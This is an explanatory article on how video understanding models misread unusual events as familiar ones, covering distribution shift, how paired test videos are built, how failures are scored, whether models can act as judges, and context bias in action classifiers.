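# Out-of-distribution failure in video understanding models

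## What makes an event out of distribution for a video model?

Video understanding models are machine-learning systems that take a video as input and return a label or a written answer about it. They often misread an unusual event as the familiar event it resembles. A simple case is a ball that rolls towards a row of dominoes, passes beside them and leaves them standing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, gave this scene to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, and GPT-4o described the usual outcome, in which the ball knocks the dominoes over. The gap was there to see. VideoLLaMA3, an open-source model, identified it correctly when the researchers asked about a single frame. (The scene illustrates a benchmark of paired videos, one with the expected course of events and one without it.)

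GPT-4o is now an old model, and the closest recent evidence comes from a somewhat different test, in which models predict outcomes from still images. *DominoBench* (2026) presents pairs of nearly identical domino scenes that differ in one quantity, and that difference reverses the fate of one person in the scene. Four of Anthropic's Claude models predicted that person's fate correctly in both scenes in only 15–16% of pairs, and they gave the same answer for both scenes in 50–69% of pairs. Two models from outside the Claude family got both scenes right in 39–40% of pairs.

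Researchers often call such inputs out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the model's training data. The term covers a wide range of cases. Rain on the lens can put a video out of distribution, and so can a sport that was absent from the training data, but neither has much in common with the ball and the dominoes.

### How a model gets from frames to an answer

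The older type of video model is the action classifier, which uses a short run of frames to assign a video one label from a fixed list of actions. The encoders trained in *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad, 2023) took 16 or 32 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. Such an encoder cuts the clip into small blocks, here 16 by 16 pixels and four frames long, so a 16-frame clip becomes 196 blocks. It turns each block into a list of numbers and mixes information between blocks across space and time. A final layer converts the result into one score per label, and the model outputs the label with the highest score.

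Training adjusts these numbers until the correct label scores highest on the training videos, but it doesn't specify which part of the picture is the action. If nearly every soccer clip shows grass, grass predicts the label about as well as the kicking does. Context bias is reliance on the setting, objects or clothing that usually accompany an action instead of on the action itself. A classifier with a lot of context bias can still do well on ordinary test videos.

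A video-language model (Video-LLM) answers in text instead of picking from a list. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (Song, Cao et al., 2026) describes the design that most of these systems share. The system first samples N of the video's T frames, where N is much smaller than T. A visual encoder turns each sampled frame into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent parts of the picture. Most systems then compress the tokens to reduce computation. A small network called the projector maps the resulting tokens into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model receives these projected tokens, Z, and the question, x, and writes its answer one token at a time, based on Z, x and the words already written.

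The language model matters for the dominoes because developers train it on a great deal of text before they connect it to any video, and in text, as on film, a ball that rolls at dominoes usually knocks them down. A model's learned expectation of what usually happens in a situation, which researchers call a prior, can shape its answer even when the frames contradict that expectation.

How much the frames can contribute depends on how they are sampled. Zhao and colleagues gave nearly all their models 16 frames per video, and their videos last four seconds on average, so a model got a frame about every quarter of a second, which is usually enough to catch a ball going past. If the same 16 frames were spread over a four-minute video, they would be some 15 seconds apart, and the whole incident could fall between two of them. Song and colleagues warn that systems can miss brief events entirely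 in this way. They add that compression discards the fine spatial detail that distinguishes a touch from a near touch; LLaMA-VID, for example, keeps only two tokens per frame. A model that never receives the decisive frame must rely mostly on what it has learned to expect.

### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test joint distributions p(x, y), where x is a video and y its correct label. Vaseqi and Clark (2026), in *Ego4OOD*, classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the link from input to label, p(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, that link changes, as when one annotator labels a hand movement "carry" and another labels a very similar movement "bring". In prior shift, the label frequencies change. For instance, the *Ego4OOD* clips from one site in India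 contain a high share of food preparation, so their mix of labels differs from the mix a model would learn from the other sites.

It helps to sort unusual events by what a viewer would notice. Sometimes only the appearance changes. Gupta and Passerone (2025) give the example of a network trained on clean images of sunny days that then has to work in the rain (*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*). The street and the cars are still the same kinds of things, and the correct labels haven't changed.

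A video can also show a class of event the model never trained on. A classifier whose classes include soccer and basketball but not hockey cannot label a hockey match correctly, unless its designers included an "unknown" option.

A familiar action can also be out of distribution when its context is unfamiliar. In mime, the usual context is missing, but a human viewer still recognises driving when a mime steers a car that isn't there. Sarkar and colleagues used mimed actions as one of their tests, and every model they trained lost a large part of its accuracy on them. Context can also be misleading, as it would be for two people boxing in a library.

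The remaining kind is a familiar scene with an unexpected outcome. *Black Swan* (2024) collects clips in which a normal opening leads to an accident, a prank or some other surprise. An expectation-conflicting event is one that visibly contradicts what the model has learned to expect from the scene. In the domino example, the ball passing the dominoes is a near miss, a physically ordinary event in which the expected contact does not occur.

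The formal vocabulary barely distinguishes the rainy street from the missed dominoes. In both cases p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, since a careful viewer would label the video the same way wherever it appeared. (If the test contains more misses than the training data, there is also some prior shift.) The two cases differ once the video is split into the scene s (the ball, the dominoes and the table) and the event e (what the ball does). In training, s alone predicts "toppled" almost perfectly. In a test where half the balls miss, s no longer predicts the outcome, though e still does as well as before. A model that learned to use s is therefore right nearly always in training but only half the time in the test. Rain causes errors in a different way, by making e harder to see.

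This is also the reason to expect confident errors when the context is unfamiliar or the outcome unexpected. Rain weakens the evidence for every label, so a model's scores may spread over several of them. In the library, however, the shelves and desks are clear and familiar, and they appeared with reading in the training data. (The gloves and punches could instead lead a model to describe a boxing ring.) Likewise, every frame before the ball reaches the dominoes looks like the start of a clip that ends with them on the floor. In both cases the model has strong evidence for an answer, but it comes from the wrong part of the video. This argument is based on how the models learn, and measurements of confidence would have to confirm it. Sarkar and colleagues remark that deep networks tend towards over-confidence, but they are talking about unknown classes.

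### The dominoes in odds

It would be too quick to conclude that a model should ignore what usually happens. Suppose that dominoes topple in 99 of every 100 scenes like this one. Before anyone looks at the ball's path, the odds are 99 to 1 for "toppled". Now suppose the frames show what looks like a gap, and that frames like these are 20 times as likely when the ball misses as when it hits. They are not conclusive, because the camera angle may be poor or the contact may fall between two sampled frames. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, says to multiply the starting odds by the strength of the evidence:

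99 × (1/20) = 4.95, so the odds are 4.95 to 1 for "toppled"

The prior odds are 99 to 1 for "toppled". The visible gap favours "missed" by 20 to 1, which reduces the odds for "toppled" to 99/20, or 4.95 to 1. That is a probability of about 83%, so "toppled" is still the better answer. If the evidence favours "missed" by 500 to 1, the odds become 99/500, or 0.198 to 1, and the probability of "toppled" falls to about 17%. "Missed" becomes the better answer once the evidence favours it by more than 99 to 1.

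Relying on base rates is an error only when the evidence is clear and the model gives it too little weight. We can represent that underweighting by raising the strength of the evidence to a power below one. With a power of one half, evidence of 500 to 1 counts for only about 22 to 1, and the probability of "toppled" rises from 17% to about 82%. Sparse sampling can have much the same effect if it drops the clearest frames and leaves the language model with only 20-to-1 evidence. An observer cannot tell from the final answer alone which of the two happened.

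The base rate a model learns in training can also be wrong for the test. If half the balls in the test miss, the starting odds are even, and the same 20-to-1 evidence makes "missed" about 95% likely. A model that still assumes the 99-to-1 odds of its training data will get these clips wrong, although it would be right to discount the same evidence in ordinary footage. When the evidence is marginal, people can reasonably disagree about whether the model is defective or the test is unfair. The model is more clearly at fault when the clip shows a clear gap and ends with every domino upright, because that evidence is far stronger than 500 to 1 and should outweigh the 99-to-1 odds.

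The figures are invented, and they model the problem that any viewer of the clip faces. They do not describe a network's actual computation, which may not involve storing a base rate or multiplying by it.

### Why the label is hard to prove

Calling a video out of distribution assumes that someone knows what was in the training data. Vaseqi and Clark point out that night-time footage or an odd viewpoint is out of distribution only if that factor, or its combination with others over time, was too rare in training. The same clip can therefore be out of distribution for one model and routine for another. Even for a single model, there may be no sharp line between the two, and Gupta and Passerone write that the idea of one ideal threshold is often unrealistic.

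For most leading models, nobody outside the company can check whether an event is out of distribution. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *OODBench* that developers keep most mainstream vision-language models closed or release only their parameters, and that collecting very rare categories does not guarantee a genuine shift. They study images, but the same problem applies to video.

A direct test requires control of the training set, so an outsider cannot run one on a commercial video model. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes such a test for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP did remarkably well on image collections meant to be out of distribution, possibly because its enormous training set already held many similar images. The researchers removed the training images that were more similar to the test sets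 than images from ImageNet, the standard reference collection, are, and trained models on the rest. Performance did not fall significantly, so similarity alone could not explain CLIP's success.

An outsider can try to infer from a model's answers whether it trained on a given video. Song and colleagues attempted this with LLaVA-Video-7B. They asked the model to describe each video at a low and a high setting of randomness, compared both descriptions with a reference text, and combined the difference with the video's length and amount of motion. Their method was 63% accurate, with an AUC of 0.68. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training video scores higher than a randomly chosen outside one, so guessing would give 0.5.) The training videos and the outside videos came from different datasets, so some of the signal may reflect differences between the datasets rather than training.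 These results are far too weak to certify a particular clip as unseen, and even a perfect method would not show whether the model had trained on very similar clips.

For open models, Lin and colleagues compare their test images with the training data. For closed models, they check whether accuracy drops significantly on the selected images, by an amount similar to the drop in open models, and treat such a drop as evidence that the images are out of distribution. This is somewhat circular, because a shift inferred from failure cannot then explain that failure. The images may simply be hard. Many of them show objects that are marginal to the scene, which a model could miss for reasons other than distribution shift.

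### Rarity, surprise and impossibility as substitutes

Benchmark designers choose videos by some property that they hope goes along with being out of distribution. The most natural choice is rarity, which *RareAct* (Miech, Alayrac and colleagues, 2020) measured using the text that accompanies HowTo100M, a very large collection of narrated videos. *RareAct* looked for verbs and nouns that are each common in that text but rarely or never occur together. It found 122 such actions, including "microwave shoes" and "blend phone", and collected clips of them from outside HowTo100M. Rarity in this text is decent evidence that a combination is new to a model trained on HowTo100M, but weaker evidence for a model trained on other data. Word counts are also an uneven guide to strangeness, since the list includes ordinary actions such as "wash window" and "drink chocolate".

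Other benchmarks assume that their events are rare without counting how often they occur. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) treats aerial clips of floods, fires and traffic accidents as out of distribution on the grounds that captioning datasets typically contain few of them. *Black Swan* claims that its events occur "scarcely, if ever" in training data but does not test this. Its 1,655 clips come from public "fail" videos on YouTube, and a training set that includes web video could well contain many videos of this kind.

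Human surprise is another substitute. *FunQA* (2023) consists of 4,300 clips of humour, creative performances and magic tricks, chosen because they run against common sense. But in *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (2021), 22.4% of the videos designed to be surprising got an average surprise rating below 50. Some participants had given a surprising scene a low rating to set it apart from scenes they found stranger. The ratings still reliably ranked surprising scenes above expected ones (an AUC of 0.938), so the problem was using 50 as a cut-off. People also disagree about when the surprise happens. *SPIKE-RL* (2025) cites human agreement of 62.1% to within a quarter of a second and 88.0% to within one second. These figures all measure what people expect, which may differ from what a given model has learned to predict.

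Physical impossibility seems to be a clearer criterion for an out-of-distribution event. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) uses it to test video world models, which predict how a video continues. The model receives the frames before a physical violation, and its "surprise" is the error in its prediction of what follows. The researchers subtract the error on a matching possible video, first over the whole picture, then only for the moments of the violation, and then only for the region where it happens. If the difference is also positive in that region, the surprise is related to the violation itself and not to an unrelated difference elsewhere in the picture.

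Training data can include physically impossible events, so impossibility alone does not make an event out of distribution. Reversed clips and special effects often contain such events, and even unedited footage of a magic trick looks impossible. Possible events can also be difficult for a model. A ball that rolls past dominoes instead of knocking them over breaks no law of physics, and most people would not find it very surprising. The difficulty comes from how strongly the scene suggests that the dominoes will fall. A tester can check for this without access to the training data by showing the same model both endings.

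## How are unusual test videos made, and how is failure scored?

To show a model both endings, a tester needs two clips that are nearly identical up to the decisive moment. Such pairs rarely occur by chance. Testers can collect existing footage, paste people onto new backgrounds, edit real clips, or have a video generator produce clips from a script. Each method can leave traces in the video, and a model may react to those traces instead of the event.

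### Four ways to get the clips

Found footage, such as the fail videos in *Black Swan*, shows real events in unaltered video. But testers can only choose from existing clips, and a model may have trained on some of them. A found clip also tends to lack a matching clip without the unusual event, so if a model misreads a skateboarder's freak landing, the cause could be the strange event, the dim light, the shaky camera or how few pixels the board takes up.

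Recombination is a more direct test of context bias. For example, the tester cuts two boxers out of a video shot in a gym and pastes them over footage of a library. Their movements stay the same and only the setting changes, so the setting should explain any drop in accuracy. But pasting can introduce visual flaws that could also lower accuracy. The boxers' outlines may flicker, the light may fall on them from the wrong side, and their feet may slide across the floor if the two cameras moved differently. For a fairer comparison, the tester also pastes the same boxers into footage of a second gym, so that both clips have cut-out edges but only one has an odd setting.

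Editing changes one thing in a video and keeps the original people, light and camera. Zhao and colleagues edited many of the impossible clips in PriorPair, their benchmark of matched pairs. They cut a clip into three to five pieces and shuffled them, put the effect before the cause, or played the clip backwards. To remove an object, experts used SAM 2, which outlines objects in video, and ProPainter, which fills the hole. Editing can leave smears and visible splices. Shuffling can also make a walker jump from one end of a path to the other, which is impossible in continuous footage but common in films with cuts. A model that reports an ordinary walk may have assumed there was a cut.

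Video generators can produce almost any event, but testers control the script much better than the picture. Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026) used generated video to build a benchmark called TheaterBench in *When Perception Collides with Priors*. One language model picked one of over 400 objects and wrote an ordinary scene around it. Another rewrote only the middle of the scene so that, for example, a banana turned into a phone. The video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 turned the scripts into clips. An automatic check rejected 63.2% of the generated videos, and 91.3% of those rejections concerned the strange middle part, perhaps because generators also learn from ordinary footage. The automatic process kept 8.6% of the initial candidates, or 1,206 clips with questions. The researchers then kept only the 984 items that people answered correctly, so the perfect human score on the final set is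 largely a result of this selection.

Generated clips can contain flicker, melting hands and other artefacts, which are a serious problem if they appear on only one side of a comparison. Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TRAVL*, started their ImplausiBench with 150 real videos. They gave video generators the first frame of each video and a caption, and repeated this until the result clearly broke the laws of physics. All the plausible clips are therefore real and all the implausible ones are generated, so a model that could only recognise generated footage would sort them perfectly. The benchmark's main questions reduce this problem by offering three implausible descriptions, from which such a model would pick the correct one about a third of the time.

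### Making one near miss

A tester using Zhao and colleagues' procedure to make a pair might want a clip in which a foot misses a soccer ball.

The tester begins with an ordinary clip of someone kicking a ball and trims it to just the kick. Zhao and colleagues took such clips from public collections, including Something-Something V2 and ActivityNet. Those collections are also available to anyone training a video model, so a model may have been trained on the ordinary clip in the pair.

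Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then drafts a description of what the clip shows, and experts delete anything that isn't visible. They also delete explanations, such as "due to gravity" in "the ball moves down due to gravity." For the kick, the edited description might be that the right foot swings forward, the foot touches the ball, the ball rolls away to the left, and the camera stays still. The second clip should keep all of this except the contact and what follows from it.

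The tester then writes one short statement about a directly observable event, in this case "The foot contacts the soccer ball", and uses it for both clips. The model must decide whether the event occurred. The correct answer is "yes" for the kick and "no" for the miss, so a model cannot get both right by relying on what usually happens. The wording should not hint at the answer. Asking how far the ball travels would presuppose contact, and asking whether the player misses would suggest there was none.

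Altering the contact is the difficult part because cutting and reordering frames cannot give a leg a new path, so this pair needs a generator. The prompt describes the same player, pitch, camera and style, but the foot now passes beside the ball and leaves a visible gap. The ball also has to stay where it is, because rolling away untouched would be physically impossible. If the foot touched the ball without moving it, the clip would belong to a separate category that Zhao and colleagues call consequence arrest, in which the action happens but its usual result does not. They prompt the generator to preserve everything else as closely as possible, so the grass or the player's shirt may still change a little.

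People then have to check the clips. For PriorPair, three experts independently reviewed every pair. For near misses, they checked that both clips were physically possible, that the event clearly happened in only one of them, and that no unintended visual cue revealed the answer. A gap that is obvious from one angle can be hidden from another, because a foot passing in front of a ball looks much like a foot touching it. Checking the exact frames the model will receive would also make sense.

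Even after careful checking, the clips still differ because the kick is real and the miss is generated. This probably matters little when a model that hasn't been trained on such pairs has to say whether the foot touched the ball, since signs of generation don't point to either answer. It matters more when a model has to judge whether a video is physically valid. It also matters when a model is trained on hundreds of these pairs, because it can learn to associate generated footage with "no". Generating the ordinary clip with the same tool would remove the cue.

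### Asking without the video

The last step is the blind test, in which a model answers the question without the video. If it does well, the question's wording reveals the answer, so a good score with the video doesn't prove that the model used it.

Motamed and colleagues' questions each have seven options: three plausible outcomes, three implausible ones and "None of the above". They tested the questions on ordinary language models without showing them the video. Whenever a model beat chance by exploiting the wording or position of the options, they rewrote the options and tested them again.

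The revision made the questions harder to answer without the video, but models still did better than the 14.3% expected from guessing. Without the video, GPT-4o chose the correct answer for the implausible clip on 22% of questions and for the plausible clip on 21.3%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 20% and 18.6%. (On Impossible Videos, an older benchmark with five options per question, GPT-4o scored 51.2% without the video.) The two clips in a pair share one question, so GPT-4o's two figures can be added. It picked one of the two true descriptions about 43% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. Apparently the true descriptions still sound somewhat more like answers than the false ones do.

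For the soccer pair, a blind test instead shows which answer the question's wording favours. A model that cannot see the clips has no reason to answer the same question differently for each, so it will be right once and wrong once whatever the wording. If blind models nearly always say "yes" to "The foot contacts the soccer ball", the wording favours contact, and a model that says "no" to the miss has probably used the video. If blind models tend to say "no", perhaps because the question sounds like a trick, a "no" to the miss is much weaker evidence that a model used the video. Tong and colleagues built a similar check into TheaterBench. A language model had to confirm, without the video, that the ordinary outcome was the most natural choice, so that the surreal answer could not be guessed from the wording.

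### Scoring ten pairs

Suppose there are N pairs. For each pair, c⁺ is 1 if the model judges the ordinary clip correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and c⁻ does the same for the unexpected clip. Zhao and colleagues use two measures of accuracy:

Single-video accuracy = 100 × Σ(c⁺ + c⁻) / 2N

Pair accuracy = 100 × Σ(c⁺ × c⁻) / N

The symbol Σ means the sum over all pairs. The product c⁺ × c⁻ is 1 only when both answers are correct, so a pair with one correct answer earns nothing. A third measure, Relative Prior Bias, compares accuracy on the ordinary clips, A⁺, with accuracy on the unexpected ones, A⁻:

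Relative Prior Bias = 100 × |A⁺ − A⁻| / (A⁺ + A⁻)

A hypothetical model is tested on ten pairs, each with one ordinary and one unexpected clip. It gets nine ordinary clips and three unexpected ones right, including both clips in two of the pairs. Its single-video accuracy is 100 × (9 + 3)/20 = 60%, its pair accuracy is 100 × 2/10 = 20%, and its bias is 100 × (90 − 30)/(90 + 30) = 50. The table compares this model with three ways of answering that don't use the video.

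| Way of answering | Ordinary clips right | Unexpected clips right | Single-video accuracy | Pair accuracy | Relative Prior Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% | 20% | 50 |
| Always "yes" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0% | 100 |
| Always "no" | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% | 0% | 100 |
| Independent coin flips, on average | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 25% | about 19 |

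Random guessing gets each clip right half the time and both clips in a pair right a quarter of the time. The invented model scores above chance on single videos but below chance on pairs because it gives the same answer to both clips too often, which pair accuracy penalises heavily. A below-chance pair score therefore doesn't mean that the model takes no information from the videos.

Relative Prior Bias needs to be read alongside the two accuracies. It is the same for a model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no", because the formula drops the sign. Coin flips score above zero in a small sample because one set of ten flips seldom splits the same way as another, and the formula counts any gap as bias. With more pairs, the score falls towards zero. The formula also exaggerates small differences when both accuracies are low. A model that gets one ordinary clip right and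 nothing else scores 100, the same as a model that always answers "yes".

Formatting can affect all these measures. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program cannot extract a verdict from it, which makes the whole pair fail. They added a formatting instruction for five of the models they tested. A pair accuracy near zero may therefore mean that a model always predicts the usual outcome, or that it doesn't answer in the required form.

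Tong and colleagues put three four-option questions to the model about each surreal video, instead of using pairs. In the perception question, the model has to say what happened in the middle of the video. In the common-sense question it gets the same options, but it has to ignore the video and say what would normally happen. In the combined question it has to find a part of the story that fits both the video and reality. If S_P and S_C are the percentages correct on the perception and common-sense questions, then

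Modal Polarization Index = 100 × (S_P − S_C) / (S_P + S_C)

A negative value means that the model does better on common sense than on the video, and a positive value means the reverse. The other measure, the Modal Flexibility Score, uses all three questions:

Modal Flexibility Score = 100 × N_all / N_any

Here N_all is the number of videos on which the model gets all three questions right, and N_any is the number on which it gets at least one right.

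To continue the example, suppose each of the ten unexpected clips came with three such questions. The model gets three perception questions and nine common-sense questions right, so its index is 100 × (30 − 90)/(30 + 90) = −50. It gets all three right for one clip and at least one right for nine clips, so its flexibility score is 100 × 1/9, or about 11%.

A model that guesses independently among four options would have an index of about zero. Its chance of getting all three questions right is 1/64, and its chance of getting at least one right is 37/64, so its flexibility score would be about 1/37, or 2.7%. A model that always picked the ordinary outcome on the first two questions would have an index of −100 and a flexibility score of 0.

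These measures have some odd properties. Tong and colleagues call a model polarised if its flexibility score is below 50, but random guessing also scores below 50 without leaning either way. The flexibility score excludes clips on which every answer is wrong, so a model could get every answer right on one clip and every answer wrong on nine others and still score 100%. A positive index can also come from a failure to follow instructions. If a model is told to ignore the video but still describes the banana turning into a phone, it has seen the event correctly.

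### Yes or no, multiple choice, or free text

A yes-or-no question names an event, so the model only has to accept or reject it. This format is easy to score and suits matched pairs, but it may also cue the model to the expected event before it has processed the video. Without matched pairs, a model that tends to answer "yes" can appear to perceive events accurately.

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise the correct description among wrong ones, which is easier than producing it. A model that would never have mentioned the gap between the foot and the ball may still pick "the foot passes beside the ball" from a list. The quality of the wrong options matters a lot in this format, which is why Motamed and colleagues put effort into rewriting theirs.

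Free-text answers come closest to ordinary use, in which someone uploads a clip and wants to know what happened. They show what the model reports without being asked about it specifically. A false report, such as "the player kicks the ball into the net", is clear evidence of an error. An omission is harder to interpret, because a model may detect the gap but not mention it. Researchers also have to grade the answers, and when there are thousands, they often use another model to do it.

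### Can a model mark the answers?

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, tested this using CVRR-ES, the Complex Video Reasoning and Robustness Evaluation Suite. It has 2,400 open-ended questions, with reference answers, about 217 videos in 11 categories. One category covers unusual activities, including some that seem to defy physics. Another covers partial actions, in which the usual next step never happens, which makes it similar to the near miss.

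Five video-language models answered the questions. Five models then acted as judges: they watched the videos and rated each answer from 1 to 5. Liu and Zhang compared these ratings with those from a debate between language models that could not see the video but did have the reference answers. They measured agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(d × O) / Σ(d × E)

O is how often a given pair of ratings occurred, and E is how often it would occur if the two judges rated independently. The weight d grows with the square of the distance between the ratings, so confusing a 1 with a 5 costs much more than confusing a 3 with a 4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. (Liu and Zhang print the weight as one minus the squared distance, which doesn't fit the formula and is probably a slip.)

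On unusual activities, GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.31, which the usual conventions call fair agreement. None of the other four judges got above 0.08. GPT-4o did better on partial actions, with 0.45, while Video-LLaVA, an older open model, stayed at about zero. (Some rows in the published results for the weaker judges are exact copies of others, so small differences between those judges mean little.)

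Video-LLaVA failed because it gave almost everything a 4. In a follow-up on a different set of 1,000 questions, 3,917 of its 4,000 ratings were 4s. Such uniform ratings can distort rankings. On unusual activities, the debate gave GPT-4o mini an average of 2.66 and the other four models between 1.53 and 1.57. Video-LLaVA gave GPT-4o mini the lowest average, though all five models fell between 3.93 and 4.00.

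Adding more judges didn't help. When GPT-4o read weaker judges' reviews before giving its own rating, its kappa on unusual activities fell from 0.31 to 0.18. Choosing the more reliable judges for each category left that figure unchanged. Liu and Zhang also trained Video-LLaVA further, which improved its agreement only slightly.

This is good evidence against using weak video-language models as judges, but weaker evidence against using the best ones. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may judge much better. The judges were also compared with a debate between models, with no human ratings. A text-only version of GPT-4o took part in that debate, so some of the agreement between GPT-4o as judge and the debate may come from biases common to both. A more basic concern with unusual events is that a judge biased toward the usual outcome, in which the foot hits the ball,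 may misread the clip in the same way as the model it is judging and approve the mistake.

A written description of what happened avoids some of this, because the judge only has to compare two texts. Motamed and colleagues compared a version of this method with human scoring. Models explained in their own words whether a video looked physically real and why, and GPT-4o matched each response to one of the seven options. GPT-4o gave much lower scores than people did after watching the videos and reading the responses. On the implausible clips, people accepted 32.7% of GPT-4o's own answers, while GPT-4o as judge accepted 21.3%. The judge had instructions to be strict, and it often chose "None of the above" when a response was only partly right.

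The automatic judge roughly preserves the relative trends between models, as Motamed and colleagues argue, but it changes the order at the top. On the implausible clips, people gave a specially trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, 52.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.3%. The automatic judge scored them about equally, at 28.7% and 29.3%.

Zhao and colleagues report a much better result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated the reasoning in each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference description. Three experts accepted all 320 ratings they checked, and a second run gave nearly identical scores. But the experts saw Gemini's scores and reasons before deciding whether to accept them, which makes it easier to agree. The scoring rules also require a 1 or 2 for answers with the wrong verdict and a 3, 4 or 5 for those with the right one, so the verdict settles much of each rating before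 the reasoning is judged. And Gemini drafted the reference descriptions, although experts corrected them. A stricter check would have the experts rate the answers before seeing Gemini's scores.

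## Do action classifiers recognise the action or its setting?

Suppose a training set has 100 clips of swimming, 96 of them filmed in pools, and hardly any clips of other actions in pools. A classifier that outputs "swimming" whenever the picture contains a pool gets 96 of the 100 right without recognising the action. Developers usually test on clips held back from the same collection, where about 96% of the swimming also happens in pools, so the classifier scores about 96% again. A classifier that recognises the strokes could get the same score, so the test wouldn't distinguish the two. They differ only on clips that separate swimming from pools, such as a swimmer in a lake or a man scrubbing the tiles of a drained pool.

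Standard collections have the same weakness. *DEVIAS* (2023), which presents a method for separating action from scene, classes UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 as "seen combination" datasets because their actions and scenes are highly correlated. To find out how much the scenes alone give away, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, covered the people in Kinetics, a collection with 400 action labels, with grey boxes and trained a classifier on what was left. On ordinary test videos it was 65.7% accurate, against 74.5% for the same network trained on ordinary videos. For some actions, including long jump and driving a tractor, covering the people in training even raised accuracy. (The grey boxes still moved with the people, so a little information about the movement may have leaked through.)

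This shows that a classifier can score well from the surroundings alone, but one trained normally might still not use them much. So Weinzaepfel and Rogez also tested the normally trained network on the covered videos. It got 38.7% right, compared with 0.25% for random guessing among 400 labels.

### Moving a person to another background

Grey boxes don't resemble anything in the training data, which makes the results harder to interpret. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, built more natural-looking test videos with their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT). To make a background-only video, one program outlines the person in each frame, and another erases the person and fills the hole with plausible scenery. For a person-only video, the toolkit keeps the person and fills the rest with the average colour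 of the whole dataset, because the clip's own average could reveal the scene (green for a sports field, for example). For a background-swapped video, it pastes the person from one clip onto the emptied background of another.

HAT has four scores:

Background-Only Ratio = accuracy on background-only videos / accuracy on original videos

Human-Only Ratio = accuracy on person-only videos / accuracy on original videos

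Swap Human Accuracy = share of swapped videos labelled with the person's action

Swap Background Error = share of swapped videos labelled with the background's action

One version of SlowFast, a classifier from 2019, was 76.61% accurate on the original videos and 53.46% accurate with the people erased. Its Background-Only Ratio, the second accuracy divided by the first, is about 0.70.

A swapped clip might show a person from a "playing violin" clip pasted onto the rink from an "ice skating" clip. If the model outputs "playing violin", the clip counts towards Swap Human Accuracy. If it outputs "ice skating", the clip counts towards Swap Background Error. If it outputs "playing cello", the clip counts towards neither, so the two scores need not add up to 100%.

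Later papers define Swap Background Error differently. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) defines it as a share of all swapped videos, while *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) describes it as a share of the wrong predictions. The original paper supports the first definition. Chung and colleagues report a Swap Background Error of 33.6% for one classifier and write that it "falsely predicts 34 percent of the validation videos as their background class".

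The two versions are easy to convert, because a prediction of the background's action is always wrong:

share of all videos = share of wrong predictions × (1 − Swap Human Accuracy)

If 16.8% of predictions match the person and 29.5% match the background, the error is 29.5% by the original definition but 35.5% (29.5/83.2) as a share of wrong predictions. Anyone comparing scores across papers could mistake that six-point gap for a real difference between models.

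Those two percentages are the averages that Chung and colleagues found in 2022 for 74 classifiers trained on Kinetics, when the new background came from a different, randomly chosen action. All 74 matched the background more often than the person. The classifiers kept about 70% of their original accuracy when the people were erased, and about 30% when only the people were left.

Pasting could itself cause some of these errors, for example through rough outlines or mismatched lighting. HAT controls for this by also pasting people onto backgrounds from other clips of the same action. The best classifier trained without extra large datasets, another version of SlowFast, got 69.6% of these same-action swaps right but only 18.2% of swaps with a random background, so the pasting explains little of the drop. When the new background came from an action with a very different setting, accuracy fell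 further, to 15.4%, and the classifier labelled 40.0% of the clips with the background's action.

A more serious problem with Swap Human Accuracy is that HAT treats anything a person holds as background, so the violinist appears at the rink without a violin. A background from another video of the same action may still contain a violin. Part of the drop from 69.6% to 18.2% could therefore come from the missing object, and a low score doesn't show that a classifier would fail on a real violinist at a rink.

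More accurate classifiers did not always depend less on the background. Pretraining one network on 65 million social-media videos raised its ordinary accuracy from 78.1% to 83.2% and its Swap Human Accuracy from 19.5% to 25.3%, but its Swap Background Error also rose slightly, from 30.8% to 32.1%. The extra correct answers on swapped clips came from clips that would otherwise have been given a label matching neither the person's action nor the background.

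### Clothing, equipment and frozen frames

A person moved into a different setting keeps their clothes, so a model that recognises only a soccer jersey can still be marked correct when its wearer is kicking a ball. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) made two linked sets of videos to separate cues such as clothing from the action itself.

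The SCUBA set (static cues in the background) keeps the moving person and replaces everything behind them with a still image, which may be a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes. A model that relies on the original setting should do badly here. Li and colleagues made the other set, SCUFO (static cues in the foreground), by repeating a single frame from each SCUBA video, which leaves neither movement nor the original setting. A model that still gets the label right must be using the person's appearance, such as a swimsuit or a bicycle helmet. A model that recognises the action itself should therefore score high on SCUBA but low on SCUFO.

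Li and colleagues' contrasted accuracy measure counts a video as correct only if the model gets the SCUBA version right and the SCUFO version wrong. They reported the following Kinetics results for two ordinary classifiers.

| Classifier | Original videos | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

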